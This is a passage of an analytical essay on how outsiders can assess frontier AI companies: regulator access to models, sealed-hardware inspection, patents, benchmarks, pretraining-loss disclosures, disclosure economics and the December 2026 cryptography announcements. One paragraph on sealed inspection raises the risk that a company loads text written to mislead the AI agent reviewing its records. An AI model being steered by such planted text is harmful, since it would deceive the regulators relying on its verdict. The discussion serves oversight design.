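An evaluator with direct access to the system doesn't have to rely on the company's description of it. Unlike someone testing the public chatbot, she could switch off any separate filter, rerun the same requests and see how much the paired training contributes. She could also check that the model she tested is the one customers use.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, usually after requested documents have left questions unanswered. It can demand access through the provider's API or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a provider that refuses. The experts have the same duty of confidentiality as officials.

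SB 53 requires a company to state how far outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require outside evaluation. Giving a third party a model mainly to evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so a company can bring in evaluators months before release without having to publish its report at that point.

Confidentiality agreements give the company weak protection. An evaluator can't forget a trade secret when she joins a competitor, and the company would struggle to prove that she had used it. The agreements can also weaken the evaluation. If the company chose the evaluator, paid her and could veto what she published, readers would have little reason to trust a favourable verdict. An agreement may also prevent even an independent evaluator from giving the evidence for her conclusion.

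| Rules | What the public sees | What officials or their experts can see | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety frameworks and risk summaries, with redactions | Summaries of risk from internal use, and incident reports | In force |
| AB 2013 | A high-level summary of training data | Nothing further | In force, with xAI's appeal undecided |
| EU AI Act and code | A summary of training content, and summaries of safety reports from companies that signed the code | Full technical documentation, and the model itself if the Commission evaluates it | Enforceable since August 2026 |
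| US early access | Nothing required | Models before release | Formally voluntary, with details undisclosed |

### Letting a sealed program do the inspection

A computer program could inspect a trade secret in place of a person, report only its conclusion and delete everything else. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) works out such a scheme for an inventor who wants to sell an idea. It addresses the problem that a buyer won't pay for the idea without seeing it, but no longer needs to pay once he has seen it.

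One proposal uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip that runs a program without letting even the machine's owner look inside. The inventor and the buyer each send in an AI agent. The inventor's agent shows the idea to the buyer's agent, and the two negotiate. If both accept, the environment releases the idea to the buyer and the payment to the inventor. Otherwise, it deletes everything.

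Suppose an idea is worth $100 million with the buyer's investment but only $20 million if the inventor develops it alone. Without protection, she reveals nothing and gets $20 million. With protection, the agents in the model split the extra $80 million equally, so the buyer pays $60 million and gains $40 million.

This result assumes that the hardware is secure and the agents make no mistakes. Stephenson and colleagues then relax both assumptions. They let the buyer's agent misjudge the price, and it is equally likely to overpay or underpay. The inventor's agent rejects any underpayment, so half of all deals fail, however small the errors are. When the inventor's share is 60%, the buyer's average gain disappears once the errors can reach 40% of the value of the best possible idea. Capping what the agent may spend raises that limit to 60%. They say the scheme preserves most of the gains from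 trade, which is generous when half the deals fail. The error sizes are also assumptions, and nobody measured how often real agents would misjudge an invention.

For security, they split the secret among five cloud providers so that at least three would have to conspire to steal it. They assume a 0.5% chance of detecting a single breach, about a 4.4% chance of detecting a three-way conspiracy, and a loss of $7.5 billion for each provider that is caught. On those figures, conspiring to steal a secret worth up to about $1 billion would not be profitable. Doubling the chance of detecting a single breach to 1% would roughly double that limit. A refusal method might be worth less than either limit, but a leading company's whole training recipe could well be worth more.

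Stephenson and colleagues model a sale, whereas a regulator would need to check whether the company had used the refusal method and how often the model refused dangerous requests. The company might load its training records and model into the sealed environment, where the regulator's program would run these checks and output only the results.

The model's assumption that an inventor can hide part of an idea but can't make it look better than it is doesn't carry over to regulation. A regulator would worry about exaggeration, because a company could load flattering records, or text written to mislead the AI agent that reads them. The regulator would also need proof that the AI model inside was the one on sale, perhaps by comparing digital fingerprints of the two sets of weights.

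A simpler alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement about a secret without revealing anything else. Stephenson and colleagues object that the buyer has to know what to ask. For example, a buyer who gets proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little fuel may expect a forklift and receive an elephant. Similarly, a regulator who asked only about a model's refusals in English would learn nothing about its refusals in other languages. An agent that sees the whole secret can notice things nobody thought to ask about.

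Mistakes would also have different consequences. Suppose five companies in a hundred misreport their safety training, and the regulator's program catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones. It would flag about 14 companies, of which nine or ten would be honest. The regulator couldn't fine a company on the basis of a flag alone, so a human inspector would have to look at the records of all 14. The other 86 would have kept their methods secret from everyone, although on average one in 172 of them would have misreported its training without being caught.

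## Measuring AI progress from patent filings

People who can't see a company's methods sometimes use its patent filings to judge how fast it is advancing. Patent records are public, go back decades and cover most countries, so reports on who leads in AI often rank companies and countries by patent counts. But these counts reflect legal strategy as well as technical progress, and they are always out of date.

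### What a filing count measures

Suppose each invention leads to at most one application, and the patent office publishes every application. Then

filings published this year = inventions made when the company filed × propensity to patent at that time.

The inventions date from about 18 months earlier, because most applications stay confidential for that long.

Growth in filings is roughly growth in inventions plus growth in the share of inventions that companies try to patent. Suppose a company makes 200 inventions in one year and applies for patents on 10% of them, for 20 filings. The next year it makes 220 inventions, and a new head of patents has it file on 15% of them, for 33 filings. Filings grew by 65%, but inventions grew by only 10%. The other 55 points come from the change in legal strategy, and an outsider who sees only the filings can't tell how much of the growth came from each.

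The number of patents granted also depends on what share of applications the patent office approves and how fast its examiners work, so it can rise because the office hired more staff.

The share of innovations that companies patent can change a great deal over time. *Innovation with and without patents* (Taalbi, 2022) traced 4,460 Swedish innovations from 1970 to 2015 to any patents on them. The share with a patent filing in Sweden rose from 13.9% in 1970 to 57.7% in 2000, then fell to 21.1% in 2015. If Swedish companies had produced the same number of innovations every year, their filings at home would still have quadrupled by 2000 and then dropped by more than 60%, and anyone using filings to measure progress would have mistaken this for a long boom and a collapse.

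Taalbi also found that companies in most industries became more likely to patent, and that the rise didn't come from growth in industries that patent heavily, such as pharmaceuticals. The growing industries tended to be ones that patented little. Stronger patent laws around the world explain part of the rise. Taalbi estimates that they account for the patenting of about 8% of all innovations, and 15.5% in the peak year of the late 1990s.

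In November 2025 the US patent office told its examiners to follow *Desjardins*, which made patents on training methods easier to get. If companies responded by filing more, most of the extra applications will become public from about May 2027. The number of published applications would then jump even if research had not sped up.

The count also depends on which patents the analyst classifies as AI. Analysts usually search for keywords and patent classes, so a company that starts calling its "automation" software an "agent" adds to the total without inventing anything new.

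### How far behind the frontier patents are

The delay matters more in AI than in slower fields because the best models are improving quickly. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. An application published today was typically filed 18 months ago, when the best model scored about 21 points lower.

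By late 2026 the true gap was larger. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November 2026, above the earlier trend, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The table covers documents that became public in mid-November and gives the best model on Epoch AI's list at each document's priority date. The times to grant are the averages Schermerhorn reports.

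| Document made public in mid-November 2026 | Priority date | Best model at that date | Points below 174 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-track patent, granted in five months | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (162) | 12 |
| Ordinary application | May 2025 | o3 (147) | 27 |
| Patent granted 30 months after filing | May 2024 | GPT-4o (129) | 45 |
| The same, with a provisional application a year earlier | May 2023 | GPT-4 (126) | 48 |

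The last two rows are close together because the frontier moved slowly between 2023 and 2024, when the top score of models without reasoning was rising by about 6 points a year.

These figures probably overstate the delay somewhat. A company may file for a patent on a method months before it releases a model that uses the method, so the application could be ahead of the public frontier on its filing date. If the model came out six months after the filing, the application would be a year behind the public frontier when it was published, or about 14 points on the trend. The gap between filing and release can also be as short as a day, as it was with OpenAI's Sora patents.

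### Innovations that never become patents

If companies patented a constant share of their inventions, filings would be a reasonable guide to growth in invention, though they would still understate the total. Economists have tried to estimate how much filings miss by taking lists of innovations compiled for other purposes and checking which were patented.

Petra Moser used the catalogues of nineteenth-century world's fairs to estimate what share of innovations were patented. According to de Rassenfosse, her estimates were one in nine for those shown at London's Crystal Palace in 1851 and one in eight for those shown in Philadelphia in 1876. Patent law is much stronger now, but Roberto Fontana and colleagues got a similar result from 2,800 winners of the R&D 100 awards, which a trade magazine gives each year to the most technologically significant new products. They found patents for only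 10% of the winners from 1977 to 2004.

That is far below the 49% of product innovations that laboratories in the Carnegie Mellon survey said they had tried to patent. Part of the gap is probably due to method, because a manager knows whether the company applied for a patent, while a researcher has to recognize the product in a patent that may never name it. The R&D 100 figure could therefore be too low, although one would expect a company to protect an award-winning invention.

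The Swedish study matched innovations to patents more thoroughly. Its list of innovations came from 15 trade journals, whose editors covered products they considered new or important. Taalbi's team checked about 3,600 of the innovations by hand. For large companies and complicated products, where one innovation may involve many patents, they trained a model to suggest matches, then checked by hand the innovations for which it suggested fewer than 20 patents. They found a patent somewhere in the world for 43.9% of the innovations, though the share was below 40% in several industries, including software and computer equipment.

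The studies' estimates differ by a factor of about four. A field with 100 patented innovations could have about 230 innovations in total at the Swedish rate, or 1,000 at the R&D 100 rate.

Taalbi then asked how well an analyst could identify the important innovations from patent records alone. Many patents cover ideas that never reach the market, so analysts usually look for signs of quality, such as how often later patents cite them. He tested these signs on patents linked to 40 very successful innovations and on others known to be minor.

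Taalbi measures the information in patents by multiplying three numbers: the share of innovations with a patent (0.439), the share of those that the analyst's model finds (recall, 0.525 at best), and the share of the patents it picks that are correct (precision, 0.753). The product is 0.17, so he concludes that at least 83% of the information is lost.

The analyst would find 0.439 × 0.525, or about 23%, of innovations, mixed with some wrong ones. The 17% is lower because multiplying by precision penalizes the wrong ones, and a different penalty would give a different total. The 2025 *Scientometrics* version of the study puts the share captured at about 15%, according to the blog post *The Invisible 85%*.

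Both figures come from favourable conditions, because the model could learn from known successes, which someone studying a new field would not have. Patents with many citations tended to belong to important innovations, but a low count did not rule out importance, since 67% of the patents behind the 40 great successes had at most one citation in their first seven years.

The loss is likely to be worse for AI training methods. The Swedish list covers things that companies sold, and trade journalists can't write about a training recipe that never leaves the company.

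### AI patents and the leading models

Companies and inventors around the world received 107,279 AI patents in 2025, 83% more than three years earlier, according to IFI Claims data reported by Axios. That is growth of about 22% a year. AI models also improved quickly over those years, but this is weak evidence that patents track progress, because almost everything connected with AI grew, including investment and the number of people working on it.

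A better test of patent filings as a measure of progress is whether the companies with the most patents built the best models. From September 2024 to June 2026, 13 models set a new record on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI made ten of them, Google two and Anthropic one. Samsung made none, although it had 20 times as many US applications on AI in 2025 as OpenAI and Anthropic, which together had 34. DeepSeek had none in that year's count, but its R1 model of January 2025 scored within three points of OpenAI's best model.

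Google is the exception, with hundreds of applications and some of the best models. It filed heavily in AI long before its models led any ranking, so its patents reflect the habits of a large company as much as its position at the frontier.

National patent counts track AI progress no better. Axios notes that AI patent grants in the United States were levelling off in 2025, yet American companies made all 13 of the record-setting models. The slowdown might come from examiners' backlogs, doubts about whether courts would uphold machine learning patents, or a lull in filings two or three years before, none of which would be strong evidence about research in 2025.

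Many of the 107,279 patents presumably cover useful work on cameras, cars or medical images. But the patents are a much better measure of AI's spread through the economy than of progress at the few companies that train the most capable models.

### Estimating the rate of progress from citations

Giorgio Triulzi, Jeff Alstott and Christopher Magee estimate how fast a technology is improving from the position of its patents in the US patent citation network, rather than from the number of patents. Each patent cites earlier ones, and their idea is that a technology improves quickly when its patents build on inventions that are central to the network.

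*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) applies the method across the whole US patent system. The procedure has five steps.

1. Define the technology by choosing the set of patents that belong to it.
2. Score every patent for centrality, which depends on how many chains of citations run through it. A patent that draws, directly or indirectly, on 10 earlier patents and leads to 20 later ones lies between 200 pairs of patents. One that draws on two and leads to three lies between six.
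3. Correct the scores by comparing them with those in shuffled versions of the network. A 1990 patent has had more time to collect citations than a 2015 one, and some fields cite more than others. The shuffling keeps each patent's number of citations, their ages and the share that stay within its own field, so that what remains reflects the patent's position.
4. For each patent in the technology, average the scores of the patents it cites, then average the results over the whole set.
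5. Convert that average into a yearly rate of improvement, using technologies whose rates are already known from performance data.

The analyst can apply the fourth step without waiting years for a new patent to be cited, because the older patents it cites have had time to acquire citations.

There is fairly good evidence that patents can predict how fast a technology improves. Christopher Benson and Magee measured how fast 28 technologies improved and compared the results with predictions based on patent citations and publication dates. The predictions explained 76% of the variation between technologies, according to *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017). Triulzi and Magee later found that the two best predictors were the centrality of cited patents and the yearly growth in the number of highly cited patents.

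With only 28 technologies, a few unusual cases could change that result substantially. The sample was also limited to technologies with a measurable output, because the others would have had no true rate to compare. The method ranks technologies well, which is what someone needs when choosing between, say, two kinds of battery.

The method is much harder to apply to frontier AI, most obviously because it covers only patents, while much of the influence between AI inventions comes through papers. The transformer reached OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek mainly through a paper, and most of what they built on it was never patented. The network omits those links, so the field's most important line of development may look less connected than the work of a company that patents everything.

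The answer would also describe the average patent in the chosen set. A "machine learning" set would include software that checks photographs of teeth and methods for planning television schedules, and large electronics companies would have far more patents in it than frontier companies.

The method also handles sudden changes poorly, because it gives one typical rate of improvement for a technology. The pace at the frontier more than doubled after September 2024, but patents filed before then would dominate the estimate for years. AI also lacks an agreed unit of performance, such as energy stored per kilogram for batteries. Epoch AI's index gains points at a steady rate, but this can't be converted into a percentage improvement because the zero on its scale is arbitrary.

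These problems are all less severe for AI chips. Chip makers patent heavily and chip performance is easy to measure, so the method might well give a useful estimate of progress in the hardware that AI companies depend on.

### Benchmarks and trademarks

Benchmarks avoid the two main faults of patents as a measure of AI progress, because outsiders can test a model soon after its release, whether or not the company patented anything.

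Benchmarks have their own faults. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index. Different tests also give different trends. In 2026, Epoch AI checked whether progress changed pace around the arrival of reasoning models. Three of its four measures showed an acceleration, but the fourth, based on the coding test WeirdML, showed steady progress. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies had not been training for.

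The strongest models can also become too capable for the tests to measure well. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has this problem when testing skills that matter for AI research.

Trademarks can reveal AI activity at companies that have no AI patents. A company registers a trademark when it brings a product to market, and the application describes the goods or services. *Measuring AI Innovation with Trademark Data* (Castaldi, Castellacci and colleagues, 2026) searched those descriptions for AI terms and matched the results with Italian companies' records from 2014 to 2023. It found 215 companies with AI trademarks and 35 with AI patents, and only four had both. Patents alone would have identified 35 of the 246 companies, or 14%.

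Digital services companies made up 35% of the trademark group and 17% of the patent group, while advanced manufacturing companies made up 18% of the trademark group and 31% of the patent group. The number of companies that filed AI trademarks grew to nearly 60 a year, while the number that filed AI patents hardly changed.

Trademarks are better evidence of who sells AI than of who advances it, since a company can register a name for a product that runs on someone else's model. Castaldi and colleagues acknowledge that trademarks, like patents, miss whatever companies keep secret, and that companies may exaggerate how much AI is in their products. They also describe patent data as timely, which is fair compared with innovation surveys, but the 18-month delay before publication is long for frontier AI.

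### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure of progress that no outsider could have worked out from patents. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better.

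*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss, also called log-perplexity. Each token's value is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss is the average of these values. If the model gave the right tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the three values are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is 0.77.

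In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. He acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that. He wants companies to use such figures to agree on limits.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token therefore grew by a factor of about 1.02 a year before February 2026 and about 1.17 a year afterward.

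If OpenAI had patented the methods behind that change in February 2026, most of the applications would become public around August 2027. The company revealed the change after nine months without disclosing the methods. The loss curve is an unusual kind of disclosure because it shows outsiders how fast the company is moving without letting rivals copy anything.

The acceleration may be temporary. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, so the jump may come from applying two years of ordinary research and unused computing power at once. If so, the loss should fall more slowly once that backlog is used up. METR's steeper line covers less than a year, which is too short to rule this out.

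The data are also open to doubt because OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code, which outsiders don't have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out.

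A larger limitation is that loss covers only pretraining. Companies later train the model with reinforcement learning to reason, write code and follow instructions, and none of that affects the figure. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss. On Epoch AI's index, o3 is 18 points higher. According to Mowshowitz, loss also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the index rose by 27 points. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years therefore didn't show up in the loss curve.

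In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much of the progress in open models lower loss doesn't explain. He took 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the loss of the base model behind each one. He fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its loss and its release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress (between 35% and 75%, allowing for error) came from something other than lower loss.

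Ivanov used his own recent samples of web pages, code and other text, and the choice of text made little difference. This partly answers another criticism of OpenAI's curve, that newer models may do well on code simply because companies now train them on more of it. He could run this test because anyone can run an open model. Outsiders have only what companies report about closed models, and Ivanov warns that his result may not hold for them.

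On 4 December Anthropic published its own loss curve in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits. Mowshowitz notes that companies use different data and different tokens, so their losses aren't directly comparable. Each curve helps track one company's pace but is a poor guide to which company is ahead.

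| Measure | What it tracks | Delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent applications | Inventions that companies choose to patent | About 18 months | Secret and published methods |
| Citation network | The typical pace of a whole technology | At least 18 months | Influence that runs through papers, and sudden changes |
| Benchmarks | What released models can do on tests | Days or weeks after release | Unreleased models, and skills the tests don't cover |
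| Trademarks | New products that use AI | Short | Who made the underlying model |
| Pretraining loss | How well base models predict text | Whenever the company reports it | Later training, about half of progress in open models |

### What patents can still show

Shares of patents are more reliable than totals. Suppose two countries each make 1,000 AI inventions, 300 of them in computer vision, and companies file on 60% of their inventions in the first country and 10% in the second. The first has 600 filings and the second 100, so the first looks six times as inventive. But vision accounts for 30% of the filings in both, because the difference in filing rates cancels out as long as companies in each country are about equally likely to patent in every field.

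Economists measure a country's specialization in a field by dividing the field's share of that country's patents by its share of the world's patents. If vision made up 30% of a country's AI patents and 15% of AI patents worldwide, the country would score 2, meaning it concentrates on vision twice as much as the world does. Chinese applicants file mostly at home, so a fair comparison between countries has to include filings in China and count each patent family, the set of filings for one invention, only once. The ratio would still mislead if, for example, one government paid companies to patent in a favoured field.

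The same reasoning helps show where products are heading. The share of AI patents that covered agents rose from 7% in IFI's previous analysis to 15% in its latest. A general rise in patenting couldn't explain that shift, although fashionable labels might explain some of it. US applications on agents rose by 40% in 2025, according to Axios, and by 62% over two years, which implies a rise of only about 16% in 2024. Because of the delay before publication, the 2025 jump mostly reflects what companies filed between the middle of 2023 and the middle of 2024.

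Companies had started filing patent applications on agents before Anthropic launched its computer-use feature in October 2024, when the public could not yet use many agents. But outsiders could read most of these applications only after the products had appeared. Software patents are usually more useful for confirming a trend than for predicting it.

Patents may give more warning about hardware. A new chip can take years to design and manufacture, so an application may become public before the chip goes on sale. Chip makers also have more reason to file, since a rival can buy a chip and take it apart. Ownership records can also be a sign of interest in hardware. The 16 documents in OpenAI's portfolio that came from the chip start-up Rain are one example, though they don't show whether OpenAI intends to build what they describe.

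Patents also help show who worked on what, and when. Taalbi has doubts about counting patents, but he considers patent data unmatched as a record of inventors, collaborations between firms and the flow of knowledge. Each patent names its inventors and carries a priority date, and details like these link Anthropic's agent patents to Adept.

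## What a company's silence says about risk

Outsiders know OpenAI's pretraining loss only because the company decided to publish it. When a company keeps quiet about a method or a result, outsiders may suspect that it is hiding a danger. Economists have a well-known argument that buyers should treat silence as bad news, but that argument depends on conditions that AI companies often don't meet.

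### Why silence can look like bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Both considered sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods. To apply it to chatbots, suppose ten companies each know how often their own chatbot gives in to disguised dangerous requests. Their failure rates are 1%, 2%, and so on up to 10%. Each company can prove its rate at no cost, and customers prefer lower rates.

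If every company stays silent, customers expect the average, 5.5%. The five companies with rates from 1% to 5% therefore gain by revealing them. Customers can then work out that the other five average 8%, so the companies at 6% and 7% reveal theirs too. The remaining three average 9%, so the company at 8% reveals its rate, and then the one at 9% does the same. Only the company at 10% stays silent, and customers can work out its rate.

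The argument assumes that disclosure doesn't harm the company, that the company can prove what it discloses, and that customers know a silent company has a figure to disclose. Robert Verrecchia (1983) worked out what happens when disclosure does harm the company. Suppose revealing its failure rate helps a company's rivals, and this hurts the company as much as adding 2.2 points to the rate. The company at 6% now stays silent, because disclosing would leave it as badly off as a company with a rate of 8.2%, while customers assume 8% if it says nothing. Five companies stay silent instead of one, and some of them have failure rates not much higher than those of the companies that disclosed.

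Ronald Dye (1985) considered the case where outsiders can't be sure a company has anything to disclose. Suppose disclosure is free again, but there are ten more companies that have never measured their failure rates, which also average 5.5%. Customers can't distinguish a company that hasn't run the test from one that is hiding a bad result, so the companies with measured rates of 7% to 10% can now hide among the untested ones. Ten of the fourteen silent companies have no result to hide, and the group averages about 6.4%, only slightly worse than the market average of 5.5%.

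### Whether AI companies meet the conditions

Disclosing a training method hurts a company much more than disclosing a result, because rivals can use the method the same day. The company with the refusal method could publish how often its chatbot answers dangerous requests without mentioning the paired training, so withholding the failure rate is more suspicious than withholding the method.

A company can usually back up a low failure rate, because outsiders can test a released chatbot. But a company that has found nothing dangerous can't prove that, and in Grossman and Milgrom's argument the companies with good news start the disclosures. A company that has found something dangerous can often prove it, but disclosing the proof may itself be dangerous.

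In a few cases a company could prove that it has a powerful method without revealing it. Some encryption is safe only because nobody can factor very large numbers in a reasonable time. A company that had learned to do this could publish the factors of a well-known number that nobody else has factored, and anyone could check the answer by multiplying. Publishing them would also tell rivals and intelligence agencies that such a method exists.

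Whether outsiders know that a company has something to disclose depends on the subject. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, so outsiders know that those assessments exist and can ask about gaps. But they don't know whether researchers have found anything with a model that the company hasn't released.

A company can also avoid finding bad news by not looking for it. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), a blog post by int08h, quotes a November 2026 story in The Information reporting that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography. Chen may have had good reasons, but if a company followed such a rule, its silence would show only that it hadn't looked.

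The argument also depends on everyone agreeing about what counts as good news. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes two companies trying to convince investors that they are growing fast and governments that their models are not too risky. That September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of ability in cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would at first have access to the strongest of those abilities. This is a warning to regulators, but it is also evidence to investors that the model is very good, so a company may want to announce or exaggerate a danger.

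In a race, silence can also mean that a company has failed, or that it is secretly ahead. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms working on a two-stage project, where neither knows whether the first stage is possible. A firm that solves the first stage can disclose the solution and collect a reward, but its rival can then start on the second stage too. In the model's only symmetric equilibrium, a firm quits if it goes long enough without success. A firm therefore discloses an early success but hides a later one, because by then it hopes its rival will soon give up.

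Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rival firms are working on a two-stage project, and each begins 50% sure that the first stage is possible. If it is, a firm solves it at a rate of 0.5 a year, then solves the second at a rate of 0.25 a year. After a year without success, a firm's own failure lowers its confidence to 38%. If its rival would have announced a first-stage solution at once, the rival's silence lowers it further, to 27%. If the rival would have stayed silent until it finished both stages, its silence lowers it only to 37%. Song and Zhao's model is about whether a problem can be solved, not about danger, but the same point applies to dangerous findings, where a company's silence is informative only if it would probably have spoken in the opposite case.

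### How much secrecy should change an estimate

The same reasoning gives a rough answer to whether a secret method is likely to be dangerous. Suppose, using invented percentages, that an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a company holds a dangerous finding, such as a way to break widely used encryption. She believes that 90% of companies with such a finding would keep their methods secret, and that 70% of the others would too, for ordinary commercial reasons.

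Out of 1,000 such companies, 100 would hold a dangerous finding, and 90 of those would be silent. Of the other 900, 630 would also be silent. So 90 of the 720 silent companies, or 12.5%, would hold a dangerous finding. Silence raises her estimate only from 10% to 12.5%, because most companies without a dangerous finding are silent too.

An announcement is much stronger evidence of a dangerous finding than silence is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies have such a finding, and 30% of them announce it but withhold the method. Suppose also that 1% of the other 900 make a similar announcement because they are mistaken or want attention. Then 30 of the 39 announcements, or about 77%, are genuine.

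These announcers do not disclose their methods, so they are among the 720. Separating them from the companies that say nothing gives three cases.

| What the company does | Share of companies with a dangerous finding | Share of other companies | Chance of a dangerous finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes its methods | 10% | 30% | 3.6% |
| Announces a finding but withholds the method | 30% | 1% | 77% |
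| Says nothing | 60% | 69% | 8.8% |

On these numbers, complete silence lowers the estimate from 10% to 8.8%, because some companies with a dangerous finding would have announced it. Under different assumptions silence could raise the estimate, but only slightly unless companies without a dangerous finding usually spoke up.

The 77% depends heavily on how many companies make false or exaggerated announcements. If 5% of harmless companies did so instead of 1%, the figure would fall to 40%. An outsider should therefore look for evidence that would be hard to fake.

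### The cryptography weaknesses of December 2026

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models "in recent months". The companies said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and were not an immediate threat to the public. They also said that the findings didn't affect the new US post-quantum standards, encryption methods designed to resist future quantum computers.

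The companies did not name the algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

Governments had already confirmed part of this. On 2 December the NSA, the US agency that breaks codes and protects government communications, confirmed in a joint statement with two other federal offices that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies judged that these were not an "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

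Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, went further the next day. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes him as saying that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. He would not name the algorithms, and he referred questions about who made the discovery to the NSA.

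This confirmation makes it very unlikely that the companies invented or misunderstood their findings. If authorities would confirm 90% of genuine findings and 5% of false ones, which are again invented numbers, the 77% would rise to about 98%. That is a little generous because it treats the confirmation as a separate check, when the British agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The NSA also had a reason to welcome the findings, because it had wanted organizations to move to the new standards since long before them.

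The confirmations give much less detail about how serious the weaknesses are. Neither the companies nor the US government has disclosed whether the findings only weaken some mathematical assumptions or break the algorithms completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*).

Silence also reveals little about risk, because for some time before December both companies had serious findings and outsiders could not tell them from companies with none. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Financial Times had described the two companies' role on 3 December, two days before they confirmed it. The announcement was therefore not entirely voluntary, and it might have come later without the government's warning and the leak.

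Companies that have announced nothing may have similar findings. Two laboratories independently found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that any company with a comparable model could do the same. An outsider might reasonably raise her estimate of the chance that such a company has similar findings from 10% to, say, 50%. Based on the figures in the table, the company's complete silence would then lower the estimate only to about 47%.

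### Reading clues in the official guidance

The NSA's warning left out the details, so cryptographers tried to work them out from the guidance published with it. Elliptic curves are mathematical methods for encryption and digital signatures, and one of them, P-256, is very widely used on the web. Valsorda (2026) noticed in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the NSA had told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two larger ones, P-384 and P-521, but still accepted RSA, an older method, as a stopgap. He concluded that P-256 and similar curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

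Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure about the same list. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and large RSA keys, so he would expect the same list with or without a new attack. Silence has the same problem, since we can't use a clue to distinguish two cases if it would appear in both.

Valsorda also pointed out that the NSA now allowed systems to combine an old method with a post-quantum one, a combination it had previously recommended against. That is good evidence that the agency is in a hurry, but it doesn't identify the weak algorithm. He also noted that "immediate and widespread" doesn't rule out an attack that is already possible but that few organizations can afford. Whitehouse's remark that the threat would remain "the domain of national security" fits that reading.

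Evidence from outside the guidance somewhat favours Valsorda. int08h reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256 was broken, though Schneier warned that cryptographers use "broken" for weaknesses that may not be practical to exploit. Google also plans for Chrome to stop trusting P-256 keys held by certificate authorities, the organizations that vouch for websites' identities, on 15 March 2027. This deadline is more informative than a general warning because it singles out one algorithm and forces other organizations to do expensive work, but it doesn't show how practical an attack would be.

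Even people with inside knowledge gave hints that were hard to reconcile. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that it had been briefed and that the matter was "a big deal". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) also quotes him as telling people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. That advice is broader than the NSA's guidance, which accepts RSA for now. Prince may have been cautious, or he may have known more than was in the guidance.

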